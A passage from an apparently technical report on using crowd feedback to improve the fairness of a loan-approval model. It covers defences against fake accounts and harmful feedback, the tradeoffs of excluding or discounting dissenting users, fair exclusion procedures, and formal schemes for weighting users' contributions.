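Letting people choose their own cases also breaks the assumptions behind the proof. The proof assumes that honest sources differ from the target population by at most $\eta$, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. It also requires $18\eta$ to be smaller than the smaller group's share. For a group that makes up 10 percent of applicants, $\eta$ must stay below about 0.6 percent. The cases that people pick themselves will differ by much more. In the first study, 26 of the 58 participants filtered the applications by age.

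Having everyone judge the same applications would fix this, but the disparity and disbalance would then be 0 for every pair of people, and the discrepancy would normally equal the share of applications on which the two disagree.

In the earlier example of four users who judge loans by affordability and a fifth who looks for equal treatment of men and women, FLEA would keep the four and drop the fifth, because it filters users by their distance from the majority and cannot distinguish honest dissent from sabotage.

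The default rule is also wasteful because it would normally drop 28 of 58 users, even if all of them were honest. In the test with five bad states, FLEA dropped about 20 clean states without hurting the results, because the remaining states had plenty of data from similar people. But dropping 28 users would discard nearly half the opinions that the developer set out to collect.

Computing time is less of an obstacle with 58 users. Training two classifiers for each pair of users means training 3,306 in total, but each would use only a handful of judgments and take a fraction of a second. With 10,000 users, the total rises to almost 100 million. Iofinova and colleagues acknowledge that comparing every pair could be inefficient with thousands of sources and suggest randomization as a possible solution.

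FLEA makes more sense for large groups of users, such as everyone recruited through the same website or in the same month. The grouping must keep attackers together, because FLEA needs most groups to be free of them. If 10 percent of users are attackers and the developer forms random groups of ten, only 35 percent of the groups will have no attackers. Grouping by recruitment channel works better if the attackers came through one or two channels.

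### Coordinated accounts

FLEA's guarantee requires a majority of sources to be clean, but one person can open many accounts, each counted as a source. An attacker facing 58 honest users would need 58 false accounts to remove that majority. At £5 per session, the developer would pay the attacker £290 for one session from each account.

Leave-one-out effects can miss this kind of attack, because they shrink when several accounts give the same feedback. The developer first has to find the accounts that belong together.

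One clue is that users mark the same applications, provided that the developer shows each user the applications in a different random order, which the loan studies did not do. Two people who each mark 20 of 1,000 applications at random will have 0.4 in common on average. Only about one pair in 40,000 will share five or more, so even one such pair among the 1,653 that 58 users form would be surprising.

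The pair could still be two honest people who both filtered for young applicants, so the developer should also check whether the accounts signed up together, worked at the same times or share payment details.

Assigning applications at random, with no option to search for others, is a stronger defense, because an attacker who wants to harm young applicants has to wait for their applications to come up. But it also prevents honest users from searching for the unfairness they care about. A compromise is to let users search freely, retrain the model only on feedback about the assigned applications, and have staff review what users find by searching.

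Capping the number of judgments counted from each account stops a single account from dominating the feedback. Suppose 57 people give six judgments each and a script uses one account to judge all 1,000 applications. That account supplies 75 percent of the feedback. If the developer counts no more than 20 judgments per account, the script's share falls to 6 percent. But ten such accounts would still supply 37 percent, so a cap protects the model only if opening accounts is difficult.

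Identity checks make it difficult for one person to give feedback through many accounts. A lender could invite existing customers, whose identity it has already verified, or require a phone number or payment account that no other user has. These checks exclude people without documents or a bank account, who are often the people lenders treat worst. They may also discourage customers from criticizing a lender that knows their name. An outside company could confirm that each account belongs to a different person without telling the lender who that person is.

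Real people can still coordinate their feedback. An advocacy group might ask its members to take part and explain what to look for, and their accounts would then show many of the same patterns as an attack. Identity checks can show that the members are separate people, but detection methods cannot determine whether their shared view should count.

### Users who turn harmful later

An attacker can also give helpful feedback until the developer trusts the account, then switch to harmful feedback. FLEA examines the data once, so it is not designed to detect this switch. An average over a user's whole history reacts slowly. After 100 helpful judgments, a user could give 20 harmful ones with effects of the same size and still look clearly helpful overall.

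The developer should therefore test new feedback separately from old feedback, for example in batches of 20 judgments. Testing every batch at the usual 5 percent level would flag honest users too often, at a rate of two or three false alarms a year for someone who gives one batch a week. A *cumulative sum*, a standard tool in industrial quality control, handles this better:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1}+h_t-0.5\right)$$

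Here $h_t$ is the measured harm of batch $t$, divided by the standard deviation of the harm from random feedback on the same applications. The sum starts at 0, and the developer investigates when it reaches a limit such as 4. If a user's batches start to do harm of 1.5 standard deviations each, the sum rises by 1 per batch and reaches that limit after four batches. Because the sum never falls below 0, an attacker cannot use a long record of helpful feedback to offset later harm.

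An attacker who stays below half a standard deviation per batch will usually escape this test. As a last safeguard, the developer should test each new pooled model on past loans that users cannot affect, whoever supplied the feedback, and compare the result with both the previous version and the original model. If the smallest change that counts is 0.03, ten updates that each lower DPR by 0.02 would all pass a comparison with the previous version, although together they lower it by 0.20.

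If the developer discovers an attack late, complete records let it remove all feedback from the attackers' accounts and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining repairs the model but doesn't change the loan decisions it has already made, so the lender also needs to know which version decided each application to review those the attack may have changed.

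## Whether to keep, discount or exclude the feedback

Developers should exclude feedback from a proven attacker. But the loan studies contain no evidence that any participant meant to do harm, and developers still have to decide what to do with honest feedback that makes a model less fair or has no effect.

Taka and colleagues divide the problem into three tasks: define bad feedback, find the people who consistently give it, and decide how to deal with them. For the last task, they suggest ignoring these people completely and discarding their personalized models, or leaving out particular pieces of feedback, but they tested neither option. A developer can also keep all the feedback, or discount a user's feedback by giving it less weight.

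### The case for each option

Excluding these users' feedback protects loan applicants, who did not choose them as judges. Someone who is denied a loan because a stranger clicked in a hurry has a serious complaint, and the stranger's right to an opinion does not justify the denial. An excluded user loses only their influence over one model, which is a much smaller loss.

This argument covers only users whose feedback does harm, because feedback that changes no decisions does not harm applicants. If the developer fixes the total weight of the feedback, removing one of 58 equally active users would raise each remaining user's share only from 1.72 to 1.75 percent. Exclusion can also hurt the applicants it is supposed to protect. In the first study by Taka and colleagues, most participants' unfair marks worsened AOD for age when the researchers used each person's marks alone, but pooling everyone's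 unfair marks improved it slightly.

The main argument for keeping all the feedback is that the developer turned to the public because experts disagree about how to measure fairness. If the developer then uses a fixed measure to decide whose answers count, users can only confirm that measure, not correct it. Pooling all the answers can also work despite harmful contributions, as it did in the study by Nakao and colleagues.

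However, pooling does not always improve fairness. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, the pooled marks lowered DPR for gender and age. Keeping all the feedback also does not treat users equally, because the people who mark the most applications and the views that most people share have the most influence on the pooled result.

Discounting makes the most sense when the developer does not know why the feedback does harm, or whether it does. Suppose a user's feedback would either raise or lower DPR by 0.04, and nobody can tell which. Keeping it could lower DPR by 0.04, and excluding it could forgo a gain of 0.04. If the effect is proportional to the weight, giving the feedback half weight leaves DPR at most 0.02 below what the better of those two choices would give. The user also keeps some influence, and the developer can restore the full weight later.

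The drawback of discounting is that it can silence people without anyone noticing. If 10 of 58 equally active users share an unpopular view and the developer halves their weight, their share of the total weight falls from 17 to 9 percent. Excluded users can at least object, but these users would probably never find out that their feedback had been discounted.

### The circularity argument

The objection to grading users by a fairness measure is that it assumes an answer to the question they were asked, which is what fairness means. Suppose half of 60 users think fairness means ignoring gender, and the other half think it means equal acceptance rates for men and women. The developer excludes everyone whose feedback fails to raise DPR, which removes 18 users from the first group and 6 from the second. If the developer then surveyed the remaining 36 users, two thirds would endorse the idea behind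 DPR, but only because the filter had removed more of the users who disagreed with it.

In the EARN Fairness study, Luo and colleagues asked 18 laypeople to rank their three favorite fairness measures for a credit model. Only two people included demographic parity, which DPR measures, and both ranked it third. A developer who filtered these people by DPR would judge them by a measure that none of them ranked first.

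Taka and colleagues have the same problem. They treat users as "fairness oracles", people who supply the right answer, but call some feedback "poor" because it worsened the measures they had chosen. They acknowledge that this judgment depends on their choice of measures and attributes.

The argument has limits, because if no measure could identify bad feedback, a developer could not identify good feedback either, or ever claim that consulting people had made the model fairer. Some standard is necessary, so the important question is where it comes from.

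The argument is strongest against a single measure that the developer picked alone. It is somewhat weaker against a long list of measures, because the user's feedback then has to fail by many definitions of fairness, although the developer still wrote the list. It is weaker still if the list includes the criterion that the user named at the start, because the feedback then also has to fail by the user's own standard.

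This objection is weak when the fairness standard is a legal minimum, because legislators set that minimum and the lender never offered to let users overrule it. The lender must obey the law even if users think it is wrong. But such a law governs how the lender treats applicants and does not require every contributor to improve the model, so it justifies a limit on the finished model more directly than it justifies excluding a user.

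The argument does not apply to users who are proven careless. The test with repeated applications compares a user's answers with that user's earlier ones, so it does not depend on any idea of fairness. Neither does evidence that one person operates ten accounts.

### Who is lost when developers filter people

Many projects filter people by how much their answers differ from everyone else's. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight workers label each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. It removed the labels of workers who agreed with the majority of the other seven on fewer than a quarter of the posts. That was reasonable in this case, because workers were judging which side a post took, and manual checks had already found some who labeled posts without reading them.

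For loan decisions, the same rule would catch dissenters rather than careless users. A person who clicked at random but marked 80 percent of decisions as fair would match the majority on 68 percent of applications if the majority also marked 80 percent as fair. A user would have to pay attention and consistently disagree with the others to fall below 25 percent.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, meaning people who answer without doing the task properly. In one dataset, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. All three filters rely to some degree on agreement between people. One estimates each person's competence,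 another allows for ambiguous items, and the third averages each person's agreement with everyone else.

In the survey of online workers, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine participant adds one mistake, so at least half of the people removed must have been genuine at every cutoff. On the harmful language data, two of the filters were more accurate than removing nobody as long as they removed less than 10 percent of the participants, and they were most accurate at 2 to 4 percent.

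Every filter moved the average answers away from those of the genuine participants once it removed more than about 5 percent of people. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Filters based on unusual answers therefore often removed people who honestly disagreed.

In a loan study with 58 users, 5 percent is fewer than three people. Removing the quarter who lowered DPR for gender would exclude far more. The comparison is loose, because Fleisig and colleagues studied filters based on people's answers rather than their effect on a model, and found only two suitable datasets among the 22 they considered. But their results are a good reason to distrust any filter that removes a large share of users. Removing people can also change individual outcomes, as it did for up to 18.6 percent of requests in the chatbot data described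 earlier.

High agreement scores can hide the loss of dissenting feedback. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, points out that projects reach high agreement by removing people or labels that differ from the rest. A developer could then mistake the high agreement for a sign of good data.

Better filters try to separate steady disagreement between groups from noise. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each demographic group has its own correct answer to a question, and that people give their group's answer when they pay attention and some other answer when they do not. The method then estimates how often each person pays attention. In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, these estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct answer for everybody.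 The standard methods also became worse at recovering the minority's answers as the groups disagreed more often.

These simulations made the same assumptions as the method, so they favor it. The assumptions may not hold for loans, where people's ideas of fairness might not match their demographic groups, and someone who disagrees with their own group would still look careless. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how much they agree with each other. That could find people who share an idea of fairness regardless of background, but coordinated accounts would also look like a group with its own view.

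In an earlier study of this concern, *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) trained models on three datasets about offensive language, irony and toxicity. Models trained on the majority's labels were less accurate at predicting the answers of the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority than those of the other annotators. The gap was 0.14 on two datasets and 0.20 on the third. Models that also learned how each annotator tends to answer reduced these gaps to 0.07, 0.12 and 0.05.

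Part of the original gap was inevitable, since a model that predicts the majority's answer has to be wrong about people who disagree with that answer. Mokhberian and colleagues also did not separate unreliable annotators from dissenters, and they warn that a coordinated minority could gain influence over a model like theirs.

*Whose Preferences?*, the 2024 study of fairness judgments on paired sentences, also found that these judgments differed between demographic groups among its 1,000 participants. The odds of accepting that a moderator could treat the two sentences differently were 21 percent lower among people with only a high school education than among those with a bachelor's degree, and 19 percent lower among political independents than among Democrats. A filter that removed one side of this disagreement would also change the pool's mix of education and politics.

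It also compared two ways of combining people's answers. One trained a single model on all the labels, so groups that supplied more labels had more influence. The other trained a separate model for each demographic group and combined their predictions by vote. Voting predicted people's answers significantly better for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none.

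Equal influence for each group may not be the only reason voting helped. Combining several models often improves accuracy by itself, and voting also helped the largest combination, which needed protection least. The models also learned what participants thought the average American would say, because the researchers had too few personal opinions to train on. Even so, a developer who worries about small groups can test other ways of combining the feedback before removing anyone.

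### Leaving out judgments instead of people

Taka and colleagues' second suggestion is to leave out particular pieces of feedback. Users lose less this way than if they are excluded. It works well when a judgment is flawed for reasons unrelated to fairness. If a user gives opposite answers when shown the same application twice, the developer can drop both answers and keep the rest of the user's feedback. The developer can also drop marks that the user withdraws after learning what effect they have.

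Leaving out judgments because of their effect on a fairness measure is a bad idea. Suppose a user thinks that nobody should get a loan if the repayments would exceed 40 percent of their income. The user applies this rule to everyone and objects to six acceptances, four of women and two of men. The four objections to accepting women lower DPR, so the developer drops them. The model then learns from the remaining feedback to be stricter with men only, even though the user wanted the same rule for everyone.

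Choosing judgments by their effect also brings back the circularity problem. It is more vulnerable to chance than choosing people, because a single judgment has an even smaller effect than a whole session. With enough judgments available, a developer could pick a set that improves almost any measure.

### Keeping feedback for audits only

A developer can leave feedback out of training and still use it to examine the model. Staff would read the objections, look for patterns and calculate the measures that users care about. This protects applicants from unchecked changes to the model, and users who disagree can still show that the developer's measure misses something.

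Taka and colleagues did a version of this in their second study, where they added a counterfactual test to their analysis because nearly half of the participants defined fairness in a way that the interface did not measure. A filter based on DPR would have prevented this kind of correction to how they measured fairness. Taka and colleagues also suggest using feedback to test models after deployment.

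Moving feedback from training to an audit takes away users' direct influence on the model. The developer could then collect their objections and ignore them, which would amount to excluding them. To compensate, the developer should offer something in return, such as publishing the main objections and answering each one by a set date.

### A floor under the model

A developer can also keep everyone's feedback in training but refuse to deploy a model that falls below a minimum level of fairness. Users' feedback can then change the model in any way that meets the minimum, and the developer does not have to decide whose feedback was bad.

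The second study by Taka and colleagues shows how this could work. The floor could require a DPR of at least 0.8 and, for attributes that start below 0.8, allow a fall of no more than 0.03.

| | DPR before feedback | Lowest DPR allowed | DPR after pooling unfair marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The pooled model fails only on age. The developer could reduce the weight of all the feedback equally and retrain until DPR for age is at least 0.65. If the changes were proportional to the weight, 60 percent of the original weight would be enough, but the gain for marital status would also shrink, from 0.04 to about 0.02. Training methods that impose a fairness limit directly could lose less of that gain, because they select the model that best fits all the labels among those that satisfy the limit.

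A floor on DPR alone is not enough, because a lender could meet it by rejecting more men who would repay. The developer should also limit how far the acceptance rate for people who would repay can fall in each group. When groups have different base rates, it may be impossible to meet several strict floors at once, so the developer needs to check that a usable model can meet them all.

The circularity argument has little force if the law sets the floor. If the developer sets it, the argument applies again, though less strongly, because users whose ideas differ from the developer's still influence every choice above the floor. A floor limits an attack but does not prevent it. An attacker could push every new model down to the lowest values allowed, so the developer still needs to look for coordinated accounts.

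### Letting users negotiate the measures

Users can also help choose the standard. In the EARN Fairness study, Luo and colleagues tested whether people without AI expertise could agree on how to measure a credit model's fairness. EARN stands for the four stages of the process: explain, ask, review and negotiate.

Each of the 18 participants first spent an hour with a researcher and an interface that explained eight fairness measures through charts and individual loan cases. They ranked their three favorite measures, set the largest unfairness they would tolerate and gave their reasons. The researchers then split them into three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences so that each team had something to negotiate. One person missed the team session. Each team had an hour to reach a decision that every member accepted, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

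The participants disagreed widely at the start. Seven preferred *conditional statistical parity*, which compares acceptance rates between groups only among applicants who match on a relevant factor, such as job or credit history. Six preferred counterfactual fairness and five preferred consistency, including two who ranked these equally. Equal opportunity and equalized odds had one supporter each. The largest between-group gap that participants would accept ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged about 9.

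Supporters of conditional statistical parity thought that comparing people with similar jobs or savings was fairer than comparing whole groups. One participant objected that age affects credit history and employment, so dividing applicants by these factors could hide unfairness to the young. People who preferred individual measures said that group comparisons overlook personal differences, but several worried that nobody could define objectively which applicants were similar.

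The first team voted to narrow the list and split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, they agreed to use the first for ordinary decisions and the second when an applicant complained. The members of the second team explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. They also held a vote, which failed because they would accept only a unanimous result. In the end, they combined conditional statistical parity with both individual measures. The third team held a debate, which two people dominated, and chose counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

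These results are encouraging, but the teams were told to satisfy every member, which probably led them to combine measures, and that is easier than choosing between them. Only the first team's agreement describes when to use which measure, and none of the reported agreements sets a tolerance. Eight participants found the interface mentally demanding. Luo and colleagues did not retrain a model afterward, so the study does not show whether negotiated measures lead to better decisions.

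Negotiating the standard before anyone saw the results would weaken the circularity argument, because users would have helped to set the standard used to judge their feedback. The argument would still apply to users who lost the vote. A developer should therefore also calculate each user's own criterion and treat an improvement on it as evidence that the user disagrees with the team's choice.

The method of reaching agreement can also favor one side. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which mediation by a language model could favor marginalized groups, whereas a voting rule tended to favor the greatest overall benefit. The comparison covered only one voting rule, so another might have given a different result. Agreement is also harder to reach with many users. Dividing 58 users into teams of six would produce about ten separate agreements, which someone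 would still have to reconcile.

### A fair procedure for exclusion

Some users will still have to be excluded, and European law has a rule for a similar problem. Online platforms in the EU must let people report illegal content, and some people send baseless reports. Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025), requires platforms to suspend the processing of notices and complaints from people who "frequently" submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must first warn these people, assess each case individually, and limit the suspension to a reasonable period.

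Article 23 is only an example to follow here, because a lender that collects feedback on its own model is not normally an online platform. One bad report does not meet the article's high threshold for exclusion, and neither does a report that is found to be wrong only after careful thought. By the same standard, a developer would not exclude someone over six judgments that slightly lowered DPR.

A platform can check a report against the law, but no such standard exists for whether a loan decision is unfair. A developer should therefore call feedback "manifestly unfounded" only on evidence that does not depend on anyone's idea of fairness, such as contradictory answers to many repeated applications or clear signs of false accounts.

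*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that collected people's preferences between AI responses and excluded some annotators for carelessness. The project relied mainly on extra guidance to improve annotators' work, but removed more than 350 who failed multiple checks. During the main phase, annotators had to explain 28 percent of their choices in writing. Reviewers then removed people who repeatedly gave low-quality feedback, copied and pasted their explanations or appeared to have used AI to write them. Asking for reasons lets reviewers assess effort separately from opinion, though it may disadvantage people who write poorly.

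A developer could combine these ideas in the following procedure.

1. Before the first session, publish the checks, the number of failures that leads to exclusion and how long an exclusion lasts.
2. After a failed check, warn the user, identify the answers that caused the problem and explain the task again.
3. If the problem continues, tell the user that exclusion is likely and give the reasons. Leave the disputed feedback out of training until the case is closed. The developer controls when the model is retrained, so waiting need not put applicants at risk.
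4. Give the user a fixed time to respond. Two accounts with the same payment details may belong to a couple, for example.
5. Let the user appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision.
6. End the exclusion after a set period and let the user return with a new session, except in cases of proven attack.

When a developer suspects an attack, it should tell the user enough for an innocent person to respond, but not the exact thresholds that would help an attacker avoid detection. Excluding a user's feedback should not affect their pay, because people who fear losing pay may give whatever answers seem safest.

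The developer should then compare the excluded users with everyone else. If 40 percent of all users define fairness as equal treatment but 80 percent of those excluded do, the checks may be excluding people for that opinion. If only five users were excluded, four of them could share that definition by coincidence (the chance of at least four is about 9 percent), but it would still be worth having someone review those cases again.

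### Matching the action to the cause

The table assumes that every new model must meet the fairness floor, whoever supplied the feedback. "Confirmed" means the developer has evidence beyond the feedback's effect on a fairness measure.

| Cause | Certainty | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Confirmed, and continues after a warning | Exclude the unreliable sessions through the procedure above and allow a new one later |
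| Carelessness | Suspected | Ask for more feedback and discount the existing feedback in the meantime |
| Misunderstanding | Confirmed by factual questions | Explain the mistake and replace the old feedback with the user's revised answers |
| Misunderstanding | Suspected | Ask the factual questions before using the feedback |
| Different idea of fairness | Confirmed by the user's stated criterion | Keep the feedback at full weight and add the criterion to the audit |
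| Different idea of fairness | Suspected | Keep the feedback and ask the user to explain their aim |
| Side effect | Confirmed by undoing single changes | Show the user the effect and remove the change if they did not intend it |
| Side effect | Suspected | Keep the feedback and test the changes one at a time |
| Attack | Confirmed by evidence about the accounts | Exclude all the linked accounts after review and retrain without their feedback |
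| Attack | Suspected | Leave the feedback out of training temporarily and investigate |
| Unknown | Harm confirmed on new test data | Discount the feedback and keep a full copy for the audit |
| Unknown | Effect uncertain | Keep the feedback and collect more |
| Unknown | No meaningful effect in either direction | Keep the feedback, since removing it would protect nobody |

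## Setting weights from measured effects

A developer who discounts a user's feedback has to decide how much less it should count.

Let $D$ be the original loans, $U_i$ the training examples from user $i$'s feedback, and $\ell$ the model's loss on one example. The developer gives each user a weight $w_i$ and trains the model by minimizing

$$\sum_{z\in D}\ell(z,\theta)+\lambda\sum_i w_i\sum_{z\in U_i}\ell(z,\theta)$$

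Feedback counts normally at a weight of 1, and each judgment counts half as much at 0.5. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback as a whole counts relative to the original data. If users suggest attribute weights, the developer can average the suggestions using the same weights $w_i$.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

The measured effect of a user's feedback includes noise, so the most extreme estimates tend to be exaggerated. *Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each estimate toward the average user, and it moves the least certain estimates furthest:

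$$\tilde e_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(\hat e_i-\mu)$$

Here $\hat e_i$ is the measured effect and $s_i$ its standard error. The true effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ across users. The formula assumes that both the true effects and the errors are normally distributed.

Suppose the true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points of DPR (one point is 0.01). Two users each have a measured effect of −4 points. For the first, the standard error is 3, so the fraction is 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, and the estimate shrinks to −1.2. For the second, the standard error is 1, so the fraction is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the estimate shrinks only to −3.2.

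Under these assumptions, the first user's feedback has a 23 percent chance of doing no harm and a 14 percent chance of lowering DPR by more than 3 points. For the second user, the chances are 0.02 percent and 59 percent. Only the second estimate justifies a strong discount. If the error comes mainly from having too few judgments, the first user would have to give about nine times as many judgments to bring the standard error down to 1.

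The developer can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured effects. If the variance is 13 and every standard error is 3, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is 13 − 9 = 4, so the estimate of $\tau$ is 2. With 58 users, the true value of $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to about 3. If the difference is zero or negative, the data contain no evidence that users differ, and everyone should get the same weight.

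### Four weighting rules

The five users below are invented. Their effects are in points of DPR, and $\tau$ is again 2. Users D and E are from the example above.

| User | Measured effect | Standard error | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 1 | +3.2 |
| B | +2 | 3 | +0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −4 | 3 | −1.2 |
| E | −4 | 1 | −3.2 |

*Removal below a threshold* keeps or drops each user entirely. With the threshold at −3 points,

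$$w_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tilde e_i \ge -3\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Proportional weights* give $n$ users influence in proportion to how much they help, and none to anyone who does not:

$$w_i = n\,\frac{\max(0,\tilde e_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,\tilde e_j)}$$

*Multiplicative weights* change gradually. After each round $t$ of feedback, the developer updates

$$w_i^{(t+1)} = w_i^{(t)}\exp\!\left(\eta\,\tilde e_i^{(t)}\right)$$

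and rescales the weights so that they average 1. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 in this example.

*Weights with a floor and a cap* respond to the effect, but only within limits. With a floor of 0.5 and a cap of 1.5,

$$w_i = \min\left(1.5,\ \max(0.5,\ 1+0.2\,\tilde e_i)\right)$$

The table shows each user's share of the total weight, in percent. The ten-round row assumes that every round produces the same estimates.

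| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Removal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Proportional | 84 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative, 1 round | 27 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Multiplicative, 10 rounds | 89 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor and cap | 31 | 23 | 21 | 15 | 10 |

Removing users is easy to explain, but a tiny difference in the estimate can decide whether a user's feedback counts fully or not at all. Without shrinkage, this rule would also have removed D.

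The proportional rule is the worst of the four for a public consultation because it gives no weight to C, who did no harm, and most of the weight to one person. Multiplicative weights change little at first but end up nearly the same as the proportional rule's. They are also easy to misuse. Each round needs new judgments, because running ten rounds on the same feedback counts the same noise ten times.

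If the effects added up and grew in proportion to the weights, the floor and cap would raise DPR by 3.0 points in this example, nearly as much as the 3.2 points from removal, while keeping everyone. Equal weights would lower it by 0.6 points. The proportional rule would raise it by 13.9 points, but only if A's feedback kept helping at more than four times its normal weight.

Developers can also require stronger evidence before they change a weight. *Community Notes by X*, a forum explainer, describes how the Community Notes fact-checking system calculates a range of scores for each item and approves the item only if the low end is good enough. A developer could likewise discount a user only if the whole confidence interval for the user's effect is below zero. Under this rule, D would keep full weight because D's 95 percent interval runs from −9.9 to +1.9, while E would be discounted because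 E's runs from −6.0 to −2.0.

### Weighting by influence on group fairness

The existing method closest to these rules works on training examples instead of people. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to estimate how removing a training row would change the model's total loss on each group. Let $I_0$ be the change for the disadvantaged group and $I_1$ the change for the advantaged group. A negative value means the model would fit that group better without the row.

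One version, IFFair-Uniform, flags rows with a negative $I_0$ and a positive $I_1$ and gives them all the same reduced weight. The other, IFFair-Diverse, flags every row for which $I_0 - I_1$ is negative and gives each its own weight, $w_i = 1-\Delta w_i$. Suppose removing a row would lower the loss on women by 0.3 ($I_0 = -0.3$) and on men by 0.1 ($I_1 = -0.1$). IFFair-Diverse would flag the row because the difference is −0.2, but IFFair-Uniform would not because $I_1$ is negative.

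IFFair-Diverse looks for the smallest total reduction in weight that meets one target for fairness and one for prediction quality. This is a linear program with two constraints, so it has an optimal solution in which at most two rows get a weight strictly between 0 and 1. The method can therefore end up close to simply removing rows, even though it allows each row its own weight.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on seven datasets with four fairness measures. With logistic regression, the measures improved by about 50 percent on average, and none got worse on any dataset. With a small neural network, the gains from IFFair-Diverse varied widely. AOD fell from 0.20 to 0.05 for age in the German credit data, but only from 0.20 to 0.14 for sex in the Adult data. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.79 on the German data and barely changed on the Adult data. Their "equality of opportunity" measure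 compares false positive rates, so it differs from the EOD used here.

A developer could weight users this way by adding up the influence of each person's judgments and setting one weight per person. IFFair measures loss on the training data. If that data included user feedback, users' judgments would be evaluated partly against those same judgments, so the developer should instead measure loss on past loans with recorded outcomes. Like other influence functions, IFFair would also have to be adapted for XGBoost.

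FairShap, described earlier, supplies another way to turn values into weights. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0, then divide by the average. The lowest-ranked row therefore gets no weight even if it helps. They also tried mixing these weights with equal ones:

$$w_i' = (1-\alpha) + \alpha w_i$$

Mixing with $\alpha$ at 0.5 keeps every weight at 0.5 or above. On the German data, a higher $\alpha$ made the model fairer but less accurate. For sex in COMPAS and race in Adult, it improved fairness with similar accuracy. A developer can therefore try several values of $\alpha$ instead of committing to the full weights at once.

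### Weighting by reliability in language model training

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between two responses. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree. It uses the Dawid-Skene method to estimate each person's error rates and the most likely true preference in each comparison. A person's reliability is their chance of answering correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers (the first response, the second response or a tie).

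For each comparison, they add up the reliability of the people on each side, leaving out ties, and convert the totals to shares $P$ and $1-P$. The weight depends on how one-sided these are:

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \tilde s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\right)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. Suppose one person with a reliability of 0.8 prefers the first response and two people with reliabilities of 0.6 prefer the second. The responses' shares of the total reliability are 0.4 and 0.6, so $s$ is 0.03. With $\lambda$ at 1, this comparison gets a weight of 0.51, while a unanimous one gets 0.88. Because $s$ is never negative, the weight never falls below 0.5.

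Huang and colleagues added the method to three standard training techniques. With one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. The method reached 37.5 percent without the weights, so most of the gain came from using reliability to choose the preferred response and from dropping likely ties, which made up 29 percent of the comparisons. On a second benchmark, the win rate of a Qwen model trained with the same technique fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

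Most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had labeled very few items. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to this lack of data, which is the problem that shrinkage addresses.

The method would need a different definition of reliability to work on fairness feedback. It treats agreement as a sign of accuracy and would give less weight to applications users disagree on, although those may be where consulting them matters most. A developer could replace the reliability scores with each user's consistency on repeated applications, adjusted for chance.

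### Weighting clients by fairness gaps

*Federated learning* trains one model across several organizations, called clients, without collecting their data in one place. Each client trains a copy on its own data, and a server averages the copies, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, adjust these weights according to fairness. Let $F_k$ be a fairness measure, such as EOD, on client $k$'s data and $F$ the same measure on all the data. With $K$ clients, the server updates each weight by

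$$\Delta_k = |F-F_k|, \qquad w_k^{(t)} = w_k^{(t-1)} - \beta\left(\Delta_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_j\Delta_j\right)$$

and then rescales the weights. The constant $\beta$ controls the size of the change.

This gives more weight to clients whose gaps are close to the overall gap, even when the overall gap is large. Suppose three clients have equal weights and gaps of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and the overall gap is 0.05. With $\beta$ at 1, the middle client's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.37, and the other two fall to 0.32. The client with no gap loses as much weight as the client with the largest gap. FairFed can still make the model fairer because every client also corrects bias in its own training.

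In tests where the clients' mixes of groups differed greatly, the best version of FairFed reduced the EOD from 0.174 to 0.017 on Adult and from 0.065 to 0.037 on COMPAS. These reductions of 90 and 43 percent are slightly smaller than the 93 and 50 percent that Ezzeldin and colleagues report in their text. When the clients had similar data, FairFed usually added little to their own corrections. With 51 clients made from US census data, the EOD for race fell from 0.062 to 0.050.

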